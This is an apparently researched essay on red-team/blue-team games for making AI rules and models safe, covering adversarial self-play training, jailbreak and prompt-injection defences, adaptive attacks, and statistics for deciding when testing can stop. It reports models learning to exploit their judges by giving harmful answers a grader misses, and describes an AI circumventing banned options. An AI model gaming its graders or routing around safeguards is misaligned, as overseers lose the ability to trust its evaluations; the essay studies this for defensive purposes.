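The teams used different judges and settings, so the figures are comparable only within a row. MAGIC and AdvGame stopped far more attacks than Self-RedTeam and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. The rise in refusals can be much larger with another model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, the share of harmless lookalikes it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, even though their game gives the defender an incentive to answer them.

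It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the design of the game. Paulus and colleagues tested a version with separate models and non-zero-sum scoring, but with a judge that scored answers one at a time and a more common training algorithm. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 22.3%, about halfway between Self-RedTeam and the full method. On HarmBench it was 14.9%, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for the full method, so most of the HarmBench gain came from the judge and the training algorithm. The full method also generates its practice games with a running average of recent versions of each model, which mattered more than the game design or the judge and training algorithm. Without that averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%.

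MAGIC reports that its game mainly reduced over-blocking. When the defender was trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full game. But it answered only 49.6% of the harmless lookalikes, although it did very well on an easier set of harmless requests. Training against a capable but fixed attacker gave the same 12.7% attack success rate, and the defender answered 91.6% of the lookalikes. Letting the attacker learn as well raised the share answered to 96.8%. The game helped because the attacker also rewrote harmless requests to look suspicious, and the defender had to learn to answer them.

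### Safe against which attacks, and by whose judgement?

The Self-RedTeam theorem covers "any prompt", but a real defender has faced only the attacks that its opponent could produce. MAGIC reports that its attacker became harder to improve as training went on, and describes the game as stabilising and reaching an equilibrium. Five published automated attacks that were not used in training still succeeded against the finished Qwen2.5-7B defender between 11% and 55% of the time. In a test of attacks that ran over several messages, with ten attempts at each harmful goal, at least one attempt succeeded for 85.4% of the goals, down from 94.9% before training. MAGIC acknowledges that what the attacker explores depends heavily on the attacker's initial training and size.

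AdvGame keeps its attacker's prompts close to ordinary language to make training manageable. The finished Qwen defender let through 7.2% and 10.0% of attacks from two automated methods that also use readable text, but 25.3% from one that does not. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a separate filter could catch unreadable prompts.

A game can also appear to settle because the attacker is getting worse. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three iterations of their game, and the improvement from each shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points, which they call the signature of a converging game. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the average rating of how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.38. The attacker was getting past the defender by drifting away from the harmful request it was supposed to make.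 The improvements may have shrunk partly because the defender had weaker attacks to learn from.

Facing more defenders can lead an attacker to find a wider range of attacks. In OpenAI's early experiments for *GPT-Red*, an attacker that faced a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths pushed it to look for each defender's particular weakness. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model on stronger attacks and on entire types of task excluded from the training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every category and 89% in the best one. Labelling errors made a perfect score impossible on some of these tests, but the researchers also write that "robustness remains far from solved".

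An equilibrium also depends on what the referee counts as harm. In these proofs, an answer is safe if the reward model scores it at 0 or above, so harms that the reward model can't detect don't count. MAGIC used Qwen3Guard as the referee during training and as the judge in most of its tests afterwards. With Qwen3Guard as judge, the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests was 25.0% for the original model and 1.9% for the trained defender. In another test, apparently on the same requests, GPT-4o was the judge and the rates were 25.6% and 13.4%. The original model's rate was nearly the same in both tests, but the trained defender's was about seven times as high with GPT-4o as judge. The tests also used different software, which may explain some of the gap, but such a gap is what one would expect if the defender had learned to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses.

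Paulus and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their pairwise judge with one that scored answers one at a time. Both sides scored better during training, but attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They think the models learned to exploit the judge.

The school laboratory could have both problems. If the red team knows only about acids and the referee counts only burns and cuts, the two sides could settle on rules that leave pupils breathing mercury vapour all year.

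## Does patching one hazard after another ever finish?

A blue team usually hears about hazards one at a time and patches them as they come. The reports may never stop, even if the team avoids cycling, where each patch undoes an earlier one, and the referee recognises every kind of harm. Writers on AI safety, law and economics have all given reasons to think they won't stop. Some of these reasons depend on the attacker's skill, and others would hold even without an attacker.

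### The nearest option not yet forbidden

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, uses the term *nearest unblocked strategy* for a problem with forbidding things one by one. If a rule blocks the best way a system has found to reach a goal, the next best way is often nearly the same, changed just enough to escape the rule.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts looking for a new one. They widen the penalty to cover any drug the AI forces on anyone, and it plans to pay people to do it instead. They ban that, and it plans an advertising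 campaign to make people want heroin. They ban the campaign too, and the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. All seems well until it is capable enough to consider altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The argument has three premises. First, something must be searching for options, so that whatever favoured the banned option also favours similar ones. Second, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none can replace it. Third, the people writing the rules must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess has too many positions to list, but a program can recognise checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of a win.

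Only the search depends on the attacker's ability. A weak attacker may miss a neighbouring option, and in the story new problems appear as the AI becomes more capable. A rule set that has held for months could therefore start to fail when a better attacker arrives, even though nobody has changed the rules.

Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A pharmacy assistant that answered only questions from an approved list would need much less patching, but it would also turn away any customer whose harmless question was not on the list.

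In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano replies that nobody is likely to build an AI that maximises one thing with a list of exceptions, because that "looks totally doomed". Christiano would rather build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. This may well be right about AI design, but it doesn't much help a blue team, which can't redesign its attackers. Tax advisers, for example, behaved like the AI in the story when they moved from BOSS to Son of BOSS.

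### Cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules have unclear cases even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Hart called this *open texture*. Definitions can reduce the number of unclear cases but can't eliminate them, because definitions also use general words that need interpreting.

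Hart argues that better drafting would not solve the problem, because rule-makers can't know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and so they can't fully know what they want. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The people who wrote the rule had decided that quiet in the park matters more than letting cars in, but not whether it matters more than the child's fun, because that question had never come up. The rule's purpose doesn't yet cover toy cars, so the blue team has to make a new choice rather than derive the patch from that purpose.

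Rule-makers face both handicaps even when nobody is looking for a loophole, as with the child and the toy car. They can fix the meaning of "vehicle" once and for all, but then they settle future cases "in the dark", as Hart puts it, and will often forbid things they would have wanted to allow.

Hart thought some rules were more open than others. A rule against killing works well because very few considerations outweigh a life, and a short list of exceptions, such as self-defence, covers most of them. No such list could define reasonable care, so the law sets a general standard and lets courts work out the details later. A blue team can judge which of its rules it might be able to finish by checking whether a short list would cover most of the exceptions. A ban on giving out recipes for nerve agents has few good exceptions, while a ban on harmful medical advice has thousands.

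*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate in which Lon Fuller went further than Hart and denied that a rule's wording could ever settle a case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but as a memorial it would make no noise and put nobody at risk of being run over. If Fuller was right, a rule can need patches even for cases that seemed clear.

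Economists reach a similar conclusion about contracts. A *complete contract* would specify what each side must do, and what it gets, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list reasons people rarely write one. Nobody can think of every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones may cost more than it is worth. A court may also be unable to check some of the relevant facts. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals developers give to AI systems are incomplete for the same reasons, and that this incompleteness is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

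These reasons apply no matter how capable the other party is. Another reason on their list does involve strategy, since someone who has noticed a missing case may keep quiet because pointing it out would cost them money. Ability also affects how much harm a gap does, because an employee who never notices a gap can't exploit it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to fill gaps in their rules by predicting what the community would condemn, rather than have people keep drafting until nothing is missing. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Leaving a gap can be sensible if both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.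 On this view, a rule set that always needs another patch isn't necessarily bad, provided that whoever applies it fills the gaps reasonably in the meantime. That is a demanding condition for AI models, given how differently five OpenAI models filled the gaps in one Model Spec.

### Does each patch open more hazards than it closes?

These arguments suggest that new hazards will keep turning up, but not whether their number rises or falls. A small model helps here. Suppose a rule set has *N* open hazards. In each round the red team finds a share *f* of them, and the blue team patches every hazard it hears about, but each patch opens *b* new hazards on average. A round then removes *fN* hazards and adds *bfN*, which leaves

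*N* × (1 − *f*(1 − *b*)).

With 40 hazards at the start, the numbers left after ten rounds are as follows.

| Share found each round | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.25 | about 4 | 40 | about 65 |
| *f* = 0.5 | fewer than 1 | 40 | about 104 |

Whether the number falls depends only on whether *b* is below 1. A more skilled red team makes it fall or rise faster. When *b* is 1.2, a better red team leaves the rule set worse, because it prompts the blue team to write more bad patches.

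Software engineers call this problem *imperfect debugging*. According to *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020), researchers introduced the idea because it was unrealistic to assume that every repair is perfect. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) gives each repair a probability *p* of removing the fault and a probability *r* of introducing another. The expected benefit of a repair depends on *p* − *r*. The patching model above assumes that *p* is 1. If only 70% of patches worked, *b* would have to be below 0.7 for the number of hazards to fall.

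In software, *b* seems to be well below 1. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes software researcher Capers Jones's estimate that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. Experienced programmers make such mistakes too. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examines incorrect repairs in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one that had been in development for 12 years.

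The figure is probably higher for written rules, because an amendment can change how people read the rules around it. Organisers can estimate it during a game by trying each new attack on earlier versions of the rule set. If an attack works now but would have failed before a certain patch, that patch opened the hazard. Six such hazards after 30 patches would mean *b* is at least 0.2, since the red team may not have found them all.

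The model so far leaves out Yudkowsky's point that attackers improve. Suppose better attackers bring two more hazards within reach every round. With *f* at 0.25 and *b* at 0.2, the blue team then never finishes. The number of open hazards settles at 10, where patching removes two a round and two more arrive.

### Closing a whole class

A patch may also close hazards that the red team hasn't found. If each patch closes *k* hazards from the same class, and the patches don't overlap, the multiplier becomes 1 − *f*(*k* − *b*). With *k* = 2 and *b* = 1.2, ten rounds reduce 40 hazards to about 4. If each patch closed only one hazard, the number would grow to 65. Blue teams therefore have good reason to look for the cause of a hazard before they patch it.

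The best example of a closed class comes from database security. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types a command into a space meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers learned to send the database its instructions and the user's data separately, so that it can never treat one as the other, instead of trying to block dangerous commands one at a time. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. The decline took about a decade, during which data leaks continued, because a good patch protects only the websites that adopt it.

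David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that there will ever be a comparable fix for *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. A language model only predicts what text comes next, so it doesn't process instructions and data differently. Blocking known attack phrases is hopeless because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. David C recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would.

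A blue team can do the same with rules for people. The hospital could keep listing the ways a second nurse might sign without checking, or it could stock the painkiller only in single-dose syringes. A tired nurse would then have to open ten syringes to give ten times the dose. The nurses might still sign carelessly, but that overdose would be much harder to give by mistake.

Testers from the American and British governments found a sophisticated universal jailbreak for Anthropic's filters. The company says it restructured its safeguards to deal with "the underlying vulnerability class" rather than patch only that jailbreak, though it patched some other weaknesses individually. The testers had documents on how the safeguards worked, unprotected versions of the models, and the filters' live scores. That access probably made it easier to explain why an attack worked, which the blue team has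 to know before it can fix a whole class of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's September 2025 account gives no success rates from before and after the redesign, so it is hard to tell how much of that class of vulnerabilities the company closed. It also mentions that the testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, so there were still other ways to get past the safeguards.

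### Could a blue team find every hazard?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the bolder claim that in the Firefox browser "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150, after an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found them. An older Claude model had led to 22 such fixes two versions before. Mozilla argues that people designed Firefox in separate modules so that they could reason about each one, and that the AI had found nothing an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

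According to the software developer Simon Willison, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through most of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported more finds by a newer model. These show that one very thorough search had not found everything, but they don't refute Mozilla's claim that the number of bugs is finite. A finite number can still be large, and some of the bugs may have been in new code.

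Even Mozilla has difficulty counting the security bugs that remain in its browser. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say that many recent releases have contained more security fixes, and they warn against judging security by the number of published advisories. Mozilla used to group some internally found bugs under one advisory and now publishes one for each, so the number of advisories can rise even when the browser's safety hasn't changed.

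Mozilla admits that AI could add bugs as fast as it finds them if it writes code too complex for people to understand. Written rules pose a further problem because, if Hart is right, some of their faults depend on choices that nobody has made yet. A law or a model specification would therefore have no complete list of faults to find, unlike a browser's code.

### Making attacks cost more than they yield

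A blue team may not need to close every hazard if it can make the remaining ones unprofitable to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues reached this view through red-teaming at Microsoft. They write that securing AI systems "will never be complete", partly for a mathematical reason. If a language model has any chance of producing a certain answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make that prompt harder to find but can't eliminate it.

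Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeating rounds of attack and repair until an attack costs more than it is worth. Microsoft used such rounds on its Phi-3 models. Laws can raise the cost further by punishing attackers and by requiring companies to follow good security practices. They expect prompt injection to become like the *buffer overflow*, a memory error that was a major security problem in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated buffer overflows, but safer designs and several layers of defence have made them much less of a threat.

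Suppose a false claim for a rent grant brings in $600, each attempt costs the cheat $20, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A success then costs $200 on average, so cheating pays. If patches reduce the success rate to one in fifty, a success costs $1,000 on average, and a cheat who only wants money will give up even though the hazard is still open.

This reasoning fails if the attacker wants to do harm and doesn't care about profit, or if many people can use the same discovery. A universal jailbreak that costs $1,000 to find costs $1 per person if a thousand people share it. Patches must also raise the cost above what the attacker stands to gain. Anthropic's improved filters made Anvil send about three times as many requests, which would deter an attacker who was close to breaking even but not one who stood to gain ten times the original cost.

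Better AI can also make attacks cheaper again. Mozilla had long aimed to make attacks on Firefox too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used a freely available model, GLM 5.3, to attack six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that let a web page read any file on a visitor's computer. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

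Such an attack stops working on a computer once that computer is updated, and Firefox has released updates more often since September 2026. Legislatures have the same problem and usually move more slowly. A government that announces in November that it will close a tax loophole in April tells taxpayers about the loophole and gives them five months to use it.

### Do patches stop attacks they weren't written for?

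*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attackers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack that nobody had adjusted to the defence. For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work, such as an evolutionary search or an attacking model trained by trial and error, and let the attack learn from the defence's responses.

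| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

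Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and their automated search could use each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. But the gap between 1% and 95% is far too big for those advantages to explain. The defences had stopped particular attacks but not most others of the same class. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

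Nobody repaired the defences during the study, so it doesn't show how they would have done after twenty rounds of patching. Nasr and colleagues offer a hint from image recognition, where researchers had the same trouble years earlier. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed there too. Generating new attacks throughout the training gave meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used. That is a good argument for repeated rounds with an opponent that adapts.

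In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) tested a repair on held-out questions in an experiment inspired by Anvil. They took a version of Google's Gemma 4 modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and gave another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 hours to make it safe again. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote example conversations, trained Gemma on them, checked the results and tried again, starting each time from the same unsafe version. It could test its work on 338 questions any number of times. The researchers held back another 337 for a final test of the version it chose.

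On held-out questions, which the blue team had never seen, a judge model found harmful help in 470 of 663 judgements before the repair and in 1 of 663 afterwards. Google's official release, with its safety training intact, had 26. The repair clearly worked on these questions, but they came from the same two published collections as the questions the blue team had seen, and no attacker could respond to the repaired model. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored close to zero on tests like this, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against an adaptive attacker.

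The repair generalised less well on over-blocking. Skye and Eam had disqualified any version that raised refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points. The chosen version met that limit on the practice questions, but on the held-out questions refusals rose from none to 25 of 348 judgements, or 7.2%. The judge had assessed each answer three times, so the final test had only 116 harmless questions, and the version exceeded the limit by the equivalent of two or three of them.

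## When should the game stop?

Testers may keep finding new hazards for as long as they look, so the organisers will nearly always stop while some remain. Before stopping, they would like to know the *residual risk*, the chance of harm from hazards still undiscovered when testing ends. Most games stop for reasons largely unrelated to this risk.

### Stopping rules in use

Huang and colleagues' code-repair game would stop after five rounds, or earlier if neither program produced new findings, the step that applied the repairs failed, or the number of open flaws stayed the same for three rounds in a row. A round without findings is some evidence that the red team can't find more flaws, but a failed repair leaves a known flaw open. If the number of open flaws doesn't change, the red team may have found nothing, the blue team may be unable to fix what is left, or each patch may open one flaw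 for every flaw it closes. The published run lasted all five rounds, during which the red team's total of distinct working attacks rose from five to seven.

Shen and colleagues' platform lets the operator set a contest to end at a cap on rounds, at a target attack or defence success rate, when one side wins a set number of rounds in a row, or when the attack success rate has risen by a set amount since the start. The platform has no automatic test for *saturation*, the point at which more rounds reveal nothing new. The researchers acknowledge that a contest could stop improving at round 30 and continue to round 100 without the final report showing it.

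The final report states which condition ended the contest, and other organisers would do well to copy that. A defence success rate of 90% is a fair measurement if the number of rounds was fixed in advance, but it overstates the defence's strength if the contest stopped as soon as the rate reached 90%, because a lucky run of failed attacks can end the test.

### How much does a quiet streak prove?

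Suppose the red team still has a 30% chance of finding a hazard in each round. The probability of three empty rounds in a row is 0.7³, or 34%, so a streak of three is weak evidence that the red team has finished. The probability of an unbroken streak doesn't fall below 5% until the ninth empty round.

A rule that ends the game at the first such streak will stop it too early more than 34% of the time, because the streak can start in any round. With the same 30% chance of a find in each round, the game will end within ten rounds about 86% of the time, even though the red team will be just as likely to find something in the next round as it was in the first.

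These figures hold only if one round's result doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful. Shen and colleagues ran three identical contests with an average attack success rate of 13%, but one contest had no successes. At 13%, thirty independent attacks would all fail in only about one contest in 70, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the zero. Their attacker accumulates strategies during a contest, and if it starts with an unproductive approach, it may well stick with it. An organiser who saw only that contest would have seen thirty rounds in a row without a success and had no reason to continue.

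### The rule of three

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 300 attempts all fail, the organisers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

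A 1% bound on the failure rate still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million red-team attempts that all fail, and even that may not be enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with that failure rate and a million queries a day would still produce one harmful answer a day on average.

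Language models add another difficulty, because a model can refuse a question once and give a harmful answer to the same question another time. Angell and colleagues asked five small safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each question, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then drew 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
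|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be due to the judge, another language model, which had 10,000 chances per question to flag a harmless answer by mistake. But a judge that made mistakes at the same rate for every model would not produce such different results for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo, so much of the increase is probably real.

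Drawing that many answers is expensive, so the researchers also tried *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to get an unsafe version, collected its answers, and corrected for the fact that the original would rarely have written them:

estimated risk = average of *h* × *p*/*q*,

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, *p* is the probability that the original model writes that answer, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe version does. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. If half the answers were harmful and all had that weight, the estimated risk would be 0.05%. The method agreed with brute force while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to measure a risk of about one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights, so most outside red teams could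 not use it on a commercial model.

The estimates also show that a safe answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence that a model will answer other wordings safely. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

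### Forecasting failures from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test was too small to reveal. They measure each test query's chance of getting a dangerous answer, even when it is too small for a tester to notice, and then work out how the highest chance grows with the number of queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 would then get a dangerous answer about one time in 60, although a tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.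 In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

They tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they encourage a developer to stop testing too early.

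Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, which takes little compute but doesn't count answers that give the same information in a different way. A smaller test sampled whole answers. In that test, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. A red team that looks only for a reliable jailbreak will miss this kind of risk.

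The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and the attackers in the study did not adapt. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting ordinary use, where past questions predict future ones well, than to forecasting attacks by someone who studies the safeguards and changes tactics.

### How many hazards has nobody found?

Ecologists who survey a forest want to know how many species they have missed, and they can estimate it from the ones they have seen. The *Good-Turing estimator* goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and a 1953 paper by a colleague, I. J. Good. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, applies it to software testing. The chance that the next find will be of a new kind is about

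*n*₁/*N*,

where *N* is the number of finds so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose testers file 50 reports about a hospital's painkiller rules, the referee sorts them into hazard classes, and ten of the classes have only one report. The chance that the next report reveals a new class is about 10/50, or 20%. If there are 200 reports by the end of the month and only four classes have a single report, the chance has fallen to about 2%. This works because a report picked at random would have been new to someone who had read all the others only if no other report described the same class.

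The estimate depends on duplicate reports, which many games discard or refuse to pay for. If a game patches each hazard class as soon as it is reported, no class is reported twice, so *n*₁ equals *N* and the estimate stays at 100% however safe the rules become.

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If two red teams find *a* and *b* hazards and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

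*a* × *b*/*m*.

The report by 智东西 on Anvil, Anthropic's automated red team, gives figures that can be used to estimate how many attack strategies remain untried. Anthropic's researchers sampled the attacks that people and Anvil had made on the biosecurity filters, and had Claude sort them into 54 kinds of strategy. Of these, 30 appeared in both sets of attacks, 18 only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's. People therefore used 48 strategies and Anvil 36, so the estimated total is 48 × 36/30, or about 58. That would leave only about four strategies that neither had used.

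That estimate is probably far too low, because both sides will tend to find the same easy strategies. Suppose there are 40 easy hazards and 60 hard ones, and each of two teams finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team will find about 42 hazards, and they will have about 33 in common. The formula gives a total of 53, and the teams have already found 51 between them, so the organisers would conclude that two hazards were left when there were 49.

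Anvil's figures may have other problems. Researchers can give it strategies to start from, and if some of those came from people, the overlap is weaker evidence of what Anvil could find on its own. The total number of strategies also depends on how finely Claude divided the attacks. Counting strategies is also different from counting hazards, since one strategy may succeed in a hundred places and another in none. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median severity score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used, so even the number of missed strategies would be a poor measure of the danger they pose.

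### What software testers have learned

The most careful work on when to stop comes from *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a survey of species. The species are the pieces of code that each input runs, which can be counted even when the fuzzer has found no bugs. A new bug is something new, so the chance that the next input finds one is at most the chance that it finds anything new. If the fuzzer has almost stopped reaching new code, the tester has a low upper limit on the chance of a new bug.

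Lee and Böhme (*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, 2025) would stop fuzzing when the estimated chance of finding anything new falls below a threshold. They show that the Good-Turing estimator can give absurd answers when discoveries come in groups. In their example, after 99 runs of a program, four pieces of code have run exactly once. The next run enters a rarely used part of the program and reaches about a thousand new pieces. Good-Turing divides the number of pieces that have now run exactly once, 1,021, by the 100 runs, which gives an impossible probability of more than ten.

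Their alternative counts the runs that contain anything seen only once, no matter how many such things each run contains. In the example, three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error was a fifth of Good-Turing's, and a tester who relied on Good-Turing would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. A game has the same problem if one attack exposes twenty hazards at once, and the organisers could likewise count that attack as one discovery.

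Underestimating the risk can do much more harm than overestimating it, which wastes time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that learn by keeping any input that reaches new code and building on it, so their chance of reaching a particular bug rises as they work. Estimators that assume a constant chance greatly underestimate the risk, and a tester who trusted them might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. These estimators are likely to make the same error with a red team that learns from its failed attacks.

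Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, discuss a simpler policy of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than, say, ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to decide whether to keep running the same fuzzer. It is weaker evidence about the program, because a fuzzer can't find bugs in code that it can't reach (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*). A red team that has stopped finding hazards may likewise have reached the limits of its skill, and another team might find more immediately.

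Test coverage is harder to measure for written rules than for code. Organisers could record which clauses each attack involves and stop when no new clauses come up, but this method could miss situations that no clause covers. For example, a park could test all its rules without finding out that none of them mentions horses.

### A last round against a frozen rule set

All these methods work best when testers make independent attempts of the same kind on something that doesn't change. In a game, by design, the red team builds on its earlier attempts and the blue team keeps changing the target. Suppose the red team makes 30 attempts in each of ten rounds, and the blue team patches the rules after every round but the last. Only the final 30 attempts test the current rule set. If they all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the attack success rate, and the organisers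 can't count the other 270 attempts to lower it to 1%.

The remedy is to freeze the rule set and play one more round purely as a measurement. The organisers fix the length of the round in advance, so that a quiet streak can't end it early. They bring in a fresh red team, because the old one has probably used up its best ideas and the blue team has been patching against its habits. The new team starts with the held-out attacks and can then adapt to the results. It records duplicates, which the Good-Turing estimate requires. If the organisers can recruit two fresh teams that don't talk to each other, they can also use capture-recapture, as long as they treat the result as a minimum.

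The attempts will still not be fully independent, because one person's tenth attempt usually resembles the ninth. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap by dividing the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than two strangers' results to 1 for identical. Ten testers who make 30 attempts each, with *ρ* at 0.3, are worth about 31 independent attempts instead of 300. The bound on the success rate is again about 10%.

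Hiring 300 people to make one attempt each would solve that problem, but they would probably miss hazards that take persistence, like those in Anthropic's public test. For such hazards, it makes more sense to count determined testers. If ten of them each spend a week and all fail, the organisers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of equally determined attackers would succeed. (The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers, so this comes from solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05.)

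If the final round finds a hazard, the blue team should patch it, but the score applies only to the version before the patch. To score the patched version, the organisers need another round with another fresh team, because the previous team now knows the rules and its attacks are no longer held out. They should therefore keep some teams and attacks in reserve.

Skye and Eam followed part of this procedure by testing their repaired model on held-out questions. Their final test included neither a fresh attacker nor biological or medical questions, so it could not show how the model would handle them.

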